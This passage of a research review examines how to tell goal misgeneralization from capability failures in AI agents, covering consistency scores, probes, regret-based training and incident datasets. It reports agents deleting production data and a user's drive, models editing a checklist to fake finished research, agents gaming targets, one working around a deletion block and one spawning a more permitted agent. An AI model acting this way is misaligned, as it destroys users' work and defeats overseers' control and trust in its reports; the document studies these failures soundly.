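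Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, agreed about the broken model and replied that the score measures only how errors divide, not their number or how much successful attempts vary. He considered the link with task length extremely robust and the link with model size complex. Another of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. Short arguments may plausibly support only one or two of a question's options, while longer ones may support more. Any model's answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the question. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the score combines several mechanisms that need different remedies.

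Later results differ partly because researchers have measured different things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often fail when they repeat a task they can solve, even with the latest models it tested. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, so they looked more consistent when measured by action type than by order.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to exclude two innocent reasons for varied answers: an ambiguous question and a model with no preference. They wrote 175 clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and sampled each model 20 times. A second model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If p_k is the share of answers in position k, then

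H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

and e^H is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2.

Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable, averaged 1.06 positions. Models fine-tuned on narrow bad habits varied much more. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, trained on facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often named Hitler when asked "Who are you?" But it did so just as often when asked "Who am I?", so its answer to the first question is poor evidence that it had adopted a persona.

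Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. They do not claim to prove that the newest models are coherent. Their questions were easy to understand, and a model that answered all of them consistently could still vary on long, difficult problems.

Models can repeatedly make the same mistake on difficult problems. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) looked at questions on which the most common of 20 answers was wrong. The wrong answers often converged on a single option, more so in larger models and those trained to reason. Selecting such questions makes some convergence likely, but doesn't explain the differences between models. However, a repeated wrong answer to a science question could come from a false belief or a faulty method rather than an unintended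 goal.

### Consistency as a test

A goal failure should be consistent if the learner has one fixed objective, but other failures can be consistent too, and competent pursuit of a wrong objective can vary. The following cases include CoinRun and three invented agents:

| Agent | Errors across runs | Errors within a run | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jams against the same wall | Same | Same | Task skill |
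| Runs past the coin to the end of the level | Same | Same | Goal, or a habit |
| Reaches the target after trying different routes | Few, though its actions vary | Few | Nothing |
| Infers the wrong sorting rule in 30 per cent of episodes, then applies it perfectly | Varied | Same | Inference about the current objective |

The first two agents both get an error-incoherence of 0, so a low score can't distinguish a capability failure from a goal failure. The last agent gets 0.7 on the parcels where the two rules disagree, because it makes one particular mistake with probability 0.3. But within any episode it follows a single rule without error, so a high score doesn't rule out competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

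Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples between runs of their multiple-choice questions. This is a sensible way to test a model that should ignore such differences, but a meta-learner is supposed to change its behaviour when the evidence changes. To measure its consistency fairly, researchers could restore the same memory state before each run and compare runs that differ only by chance. They should also measure whether errors within a run agree with each other, which a co-author acknowledged the team had not studied.

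A learner that explores different routes looks inconsistent if researchers compare its actions, but may look perfectly consistent if they compare outcomes. Hägele and colleagues' programming score is based on the tests that the finished code passes, so different ways of writing a working program don't count against a model. A commenter on RobertM's post added that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, so even an agent that skilfully pursues one goal can produce varied outcomes.

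A consistency score can show that a failure repeats. If outcomes vary while the situation and the evidence stay the same, the score is also evidence against a single fixed goal, unless that goal gives the agent a reason to vary its behavior. It can't show whether a failure comes from the agent's capabilities, beliefs or goals. To determine that, researchers need to change the situation and check whether the failure changes as a candidate goal would predict, or find other evidence of what the agent believes.

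### Looking for beliefs and goals inside the network

One source of such evidence is a probe, a small network that researchers train to read specific information from a larger network's activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text, but its activations held only a rough map. The probes identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly and placed the model and its goal within about two cells of their true positions.

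Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. They found that 57.9 per cent of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the map. This suggests that the model often aimed for the goal but was wrong about where things were, a mistake that may not be visible from behaviour alone.

The evidence is limited because some random errors would match the decoded map by chance. The map was also not a better predictor overall, since 82.5 per cent of all moves were optimal on it, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid. Allowing several possible positions for the model and its goal raised the decoded map's figure, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

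Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information the probes found. They replaced some of its activations with activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they edited all layers at once. Editing a single layer at the points where the probes read the map had no effect, so they could not establish that the decoded map causes the model's choices.

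In another test, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Researchers who probed only for the location of the goal would miss this attraction to the key.

The model's input contained everything it needed from the start, so the study did not test its ability to adapt. In MEDAL-ADR, researchers could probe for an expected penalty at the partner's next sphere instead of rewarding the agent for predicting it. They would also need to check that changing this expectation changes the agent's behavior.

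*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely the policy is among near-optimal policies for random reward functions than among policies drawn at random. Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether it was fine-tuned with feedback on every token of a text or on only one or ten. The classifiers worked to some extent on a new dataset, but sparse feedback in training is only loosely related to having a goal.

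### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes how well a system fits the observer's formal model rather than a property of the system itself. They also doubt that probes can find goals, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This result is a bigger problem for a universal goal detector than for a probe trained and tested on a single network.

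Some of their counterexamples don't work against MEG. For example, MEG gives a score of zero to a mouse wandering a grid with no cheese. The mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so assuming that cheese is its goal predicts its moves no better than chance. They argue that this mouse would count as pursuing cheese, because every strategy is equally good for getting it.

Their argument about detail is stronger. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. On a grid with one piece of cheese and a hungry mouse, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. With a second mouse, the calculation soon becomes intractable, because each animal's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

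The best reply is that the result can still be useful even though the observer chooses the candidate goals. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables. Two observers who use the same variables, utilities and environment will get the same score. They can also find out that their candidate goals were poor, because a badly chosen goal will not predict what the system does next. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this practical use of the scores, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

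The mouse's three possible goals also predict different behaviour in other situations, such as when an observer adds a second piece of cheese or feeds the mouse first. If the mouse will only ever be hungry and alone with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same behaviour. Otherwise, the observer has to test the mouse in the other situations it will face, because a score from the original grid can't show which goal will predict its behaviour there.

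## Why the label matters for risk

Langosco and colleagues suggested that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than a capability failure, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. The full argument rests on three claims: that competent pursuit of a wrong goal does more harm than confusion, that capability failures fade as systems improve while goal failures grow, and that the usual fix for incompetence can make a wrong goal worse. All three are open to objections, and how well they hold up affects how much effort a diagnosis is worth.

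### Confusion, mastery and the range between

MEDAL-ADR scored far below a random policy when paired with a misleading partner because it followed that partner so well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the same idea. It compares an agent whose policy contains no information about its surroundings or its designers' wishes with one that knows its surroundings perfectly but maximizes an unrelated reward. A humanoid robot run by an untrained network will probably fall over and stay down. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

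They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. The proof concerns rewards that designers specify, and it assumes that, once we know what the designers want, the agent's objective carries no further information about the environment. A goal picked up in training, such as running right because the coins were always on the right, may well carry such information, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

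The claim that incompetence is safe also needs a qualification. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They argue that it would need considerable skill even to get a change accepted, let alone to cause serious damage, but this is true only if somebody reviews the changes.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, several of which involve agents that nobody was checking. Claude Code ran a command that deleted a whole production system, including 2.5 years of student submissions. Google's Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, erased a user's entire D: drive. Kiro, a coding tool Amazon used internally, caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating an environment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think misread instructions or a failure to foresee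 consequences may explain such cases better than a hidden aim does.

These agents could operate powerful tools but lacked the skill to know when not to use them. An untrained network, by contrast, would hardly ever type a valid deletion command. Most current systems, like these agents, fall between a random agent and a perfect optimizer, so a comparison of only those two extremes leaves them out.

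The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of a deployment that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. All three matter for clumsy agents too. We can also measure harm without first knowing its cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) places an agent's result on a scale between two reference values. One is the value if nobody deploys an agent, and the other, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If these are 100 and 20, a robot that breaks a vase and leaves 99.9 has gone about 0.1 per cent of the way down, and an agent that leaves 40 has gone 75 per cent.

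The label helps predict what an agent will do after a failure. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) considers an agent that has to fix a storage overflow and deletes the production database. The agent misused a capability if it was still trying to free space, but its task had drifted if destroying data had become its objective. The database is lost in both cases, but an agent trying to free space has no reason to continue once there is enough, while an agent trying to destroy data has a reason to look for the backups.

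### What happens as systems improve

There is fairly good evidence that incompetence fades as models become more capable. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failed episodes from twelve language models that had to work out a project's true requirements. Collapses, in which the agent repeated identical calls or filled its context by rereading files, made up 14 of 18 failures (78 per cent) among the small open models but only 12 per cent among frontier models.

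Most of the other failures happened because the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 25 episodes, the agent replaced a documented rule with its own and defended it. In 21, the agent ran a check that showed the violation but never fixed it in four submissions. This looks like the predicted shift from incompetence to wrong goals, but the audit covers only failures, so it shows how the mix of failures changes, not whether any kind becomes more common. Misreading evidence about the current task is also different from having a persistent wrong goal.

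Other comparisons between models show no steady trend. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents that encountered both instructions relevant to the user's task and distracting ones. GPT-5.5 was the most capable but did comparatively badly at following only the relevant instructions, while Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well at this as its capability would suggest. The agents often obeyed every instruction. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to meet performance targets. In some families the larger model gamed the target where the smaller one had behaved safely, but in the Qwen3.6 family the larger model was markedly safer because it more often foresaw the harm and admitted missing the target.

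The best evidence that capability makes unwanted behaviour worse concerns faulty rewards. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was misspecified, sometimes suddenly. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems exploit mistakes in their feedback more often. In those cases the unwanted behaviour earned reward during training. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct, so these results apply to it only by analogy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

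Greater capability clearly increases the damage that a given wrong goal can do. Whether it also makes wrong goals more likely remains unsettled.

### When a cure for one failure feeds the other

A better model of the world can also help an agent plan towards a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues therefore conclude that measures that normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the problem is goal misgeneralization.

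A small calculation, invented for this report, shows when this matters. Suppose an agent reaches whatever it aims at with probability q, and the probability that its aim is wrong is w. Reaching the intended target is worth B, reaching the wrong one costs H, and missing altogether costs M. The expected value is

q × [(1 − w)B − wH] − (1 − q)M

Making the agent more skilful raises q, which helps only if

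w < (B + M) / (B + H)

| Value of success (B) | Harm from the wrong target (H) | Harm from missing (M) | More skill helps if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 100% |

If a goal failure would be disastrous and a capability failure harmless, even a 1 per cent chance that an agent has the wrong goal is enough to make greater capability not worth the risk. The case for limiting capability is weaker when capability failures also cause harm. If they do as much damage as goal failures, greater capability is always worth having unless the goal is certainly wrong. Ngo and colleagues' argument therefore depends on the claim that capability failures are comparatively harmless, which can be false for an agent with wide permissions.

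### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax regret training as a remedy for wrong goals. It replaces the usual fixed mix of training levels with levels chosen by an adversary. Regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. The adversary looks for the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it there.

In the earlier example, only 2 per cent of training levels were distinguishing, so an agent that lost 0.6 on each of them could still pass ordinary training, which had a tolerance of 0.03. An adversary would give the agent only distinguishing levels, and the agent would fail.

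The theorem generalizes this. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within 0.03 of that minimum loses at most 0.03 on its worst level. Its average loss after deployment is therefore also at most 0.03, whatever the proxy was and whatever mix of levels it meets, as long as the adversary could have chosen those levels.

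The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense, but test levels had ten keys and three chests.

| Maze | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Minimax regret training |
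|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded with 1%, and some with fewer |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares too small for ordinary training |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Ranged from very robust to worse than ordinary training, depending on how it measured regret |

The strongest version edited levels as well as replaying them, and the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for each level. It worked in all three mazes at every proportion of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

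Outside such small mazes, the best possible score is usually unknown, so a more realistic version of the method estimates it from the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. In the key maze, an agent seldom scored well by chance on levels with only three chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could do. As a result, the adversary selected the levels that mattered too rarely, and the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also had nothing to amplify when training contained no distinguishing levels, unless its edits could create some.

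In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose a better estimate of regret and a denser training signal for the program that generates levels. Together these outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aimed for good performance on unfamiliar levels in general, so it is still unclear whether their estimate would have fixed the failure in the key maze.

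The remedy has two further limitations for meta-learners. It needs a correct reward on rare levels, the ones designers are most likely to have overlooked. Also, the agents in these experiments had no memory. A meta-learner has to discover its task, so even an ideal one loses some reward in the process, as the bandit player did by trying the worse arm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues adjust their bound for hidden levels to allow for this unavoidable loss, but an adversary would also have to distinguish it from the loss caused by a wrong goal.

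### Would more variety cure both?

Researchers first promoted adversarial level design as a way to make agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar levels. If it also prevents agents from learning the wrong goals, developers could use it without first deciding whether a failure came from the agent's capabilities or its goals.

But training has to vary the right things. The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned to run right, because the coin's position never varied. Another 100,000 such levels might have improved their jumping but would not have taught them to prefer the coin. Variety can even broaden what an agent pursues. Brown and Young found that agents trained on goals with more distinct colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of object.

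An adversary choosing MEDAL-ADR's training partners would probably have picked misleading ones, because the agent did worst with them. Training with those partners might have given the agent whatever it lacked, even if nobody knew what that was. When designers choose the variation by hand, they need some idea of what went wrong, so it still matters whether the failure is labeled as one of capability or of goals.

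### How little the known examples show

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that any of this supports fears of catastrophe. He points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not disempower humanity. A system would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the loss. He argues that no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to meeting either condition, and that many of them depend on very simple systems.

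He is right that examples like the mouse that hoards keys illustrate a mechanism but provide almost no evidence about scale. He also expects misgeneralization to narrow as systems train on a wider range of situations, but his evidence for this is weaker. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it explained why that would be a mistake. A model that can correctly describe what the game rewards might still not act on that description, so a correct explanation can't rule out goal misgeneralization.

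Hadshar questions the diagnosis of goal failure. All the examples found for the 2023 review were demonstrations, none had caused harm in the real world, and researchers could observe only the systems' behaviour. Systems with wrong goals also tend to be visibly incompetent. An image classifier that has learned to call a tumour malignant whenever there is a ruler in the photograph will be bad at diagnosis, and we could describe this as a failure of either capability or goals. Hadshar infers that developers are unlikely to deploy systems with very wrong goals.

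That filter offers some reassurance, but it works only on goals that show up in testing. The remaining goals look harmless until the situation changes. Hadshar similarly says that misspecified goals could do large-scale harm only if they were subtle enough to survive until deployment and then diverged sharply.

### Labels that go out of date

A meta-learner can become more competent while a test is running. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed how much a model's competence can change with its weights fixed. They gave language models several attempts at a task within one context. After each attempt, the model saw its reward and, if the reward was low, had to reflect on how to do better. In one task, the model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to make it look as if it had finished research it had never done.

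GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but did it in 2 per cent of the series with reflection. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent, and more capable models tended to start doing it in fewer rounds. These models included GPT-4o, which gave Thorstad sensible answers. The researchers designed the tasks so that only cheating earned a high reward, and they used a prompt that pressed the models to improve, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

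Someone who watched only the first attempt would usually have seen an honest model with a low reward. This suggests that a label given early in a task may not hold later, though McKee-Reid and colleagues did not test this for meta-learned agents in general. For example, a learner might aim for the wrong door but keep getting stuck in unfamiliar corridors. A short test would show a capability failure. Fifty attempts later, the learner would know the corridors and reach the wrong door every time, though neither its weights nor its aim had changed.

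The change can also go the other way. In the guide game, a learner with a prior of one in a million appeared committed to following its guide through six penalties, then left after the seventh. Evaluators should therefore record how much experience a learner had when they labelled it, and keep testing until its behaviour stops changing.

### Ambiguous cases outside the laboratory

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had to label thousands of ambiguous reports of possible scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour such as ignoring instructions or concealing mistakes. A language model selected 183,420 posts for closer study from about 3.4 million made between October 2025 and March 2026. A stronger model scored each one from 0 to 9, with instructions to treat a case as a mundane error when in doubt. If an ordinary explanation was at least as plausible as scheming,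 the post scored below 5 and did not count.

Without duplicates, the dataset contained 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would have left 182. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In the one that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. On 52 test posts, the scoring model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The labels could still be wrong, because people and models may share a mistaken idea of what an ordinary error looks like.

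Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't say whether the systems changed, more people used agents, or users reported more. They also consider the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals inherently blurred, and they expect mundane explanations to become less plausible as models improve. If they are right, people who always assume error will miss more real cases of goal failure each year.

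*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 programming sessions, defines misalignment differently. It counts any failure to carry out an explicit instruction correctly as misalignment if the developer has to step in. Many of those cases would be mundane errors under the other definition, so the two sets of counts are not comparable.

### The cost of each mistake

| | Developers treat it as a capability failure | Developers treat it as a goal failure |
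|---|---|---|
| It is a capability failure | Practice, information or better tools may fix it | They look for an aim that isn't there, and the missing skill can cause another accident |
| It is a goal failure | The agent gets better at reaching the wrong target, and higher scores may earn it wider permissions | They look for training or instructions that separate the two goals |

Assuming that a failure was an ordinary mistake makes sense for researchers who want a credible count of incidents, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to give an agent more skill or more access. The rule discards cases where a wrong goal is no more likely than an ordinary mistake. Yet if pursuing a wrong goal would do 99 times as much harm as success would do good, and an ordinary mistake would do no harm, a chance of just over 1 per cent that the goal is wrong should stop the upgrade.

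Wrongly blaming an agent's goal can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or some combination, rather than automatically blaming the objective. If Antigravity's developers had concluded that its goal was to destroy data, they might have retrained that goal and left it just as likely to misinterpret the next request. A prompt asking the user to confirm the deletion could have saved the drive's data.

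Confirmation steps, backups and narrow permissions reduce the damage from both capability failures and goal failures, so developers can add them before diagnosing the failure. But their protection is less certain against an agent that works around obstacles. In one reported incident, a system recognized that it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them. In another, a Gemini agent restricted to planning reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change the code.
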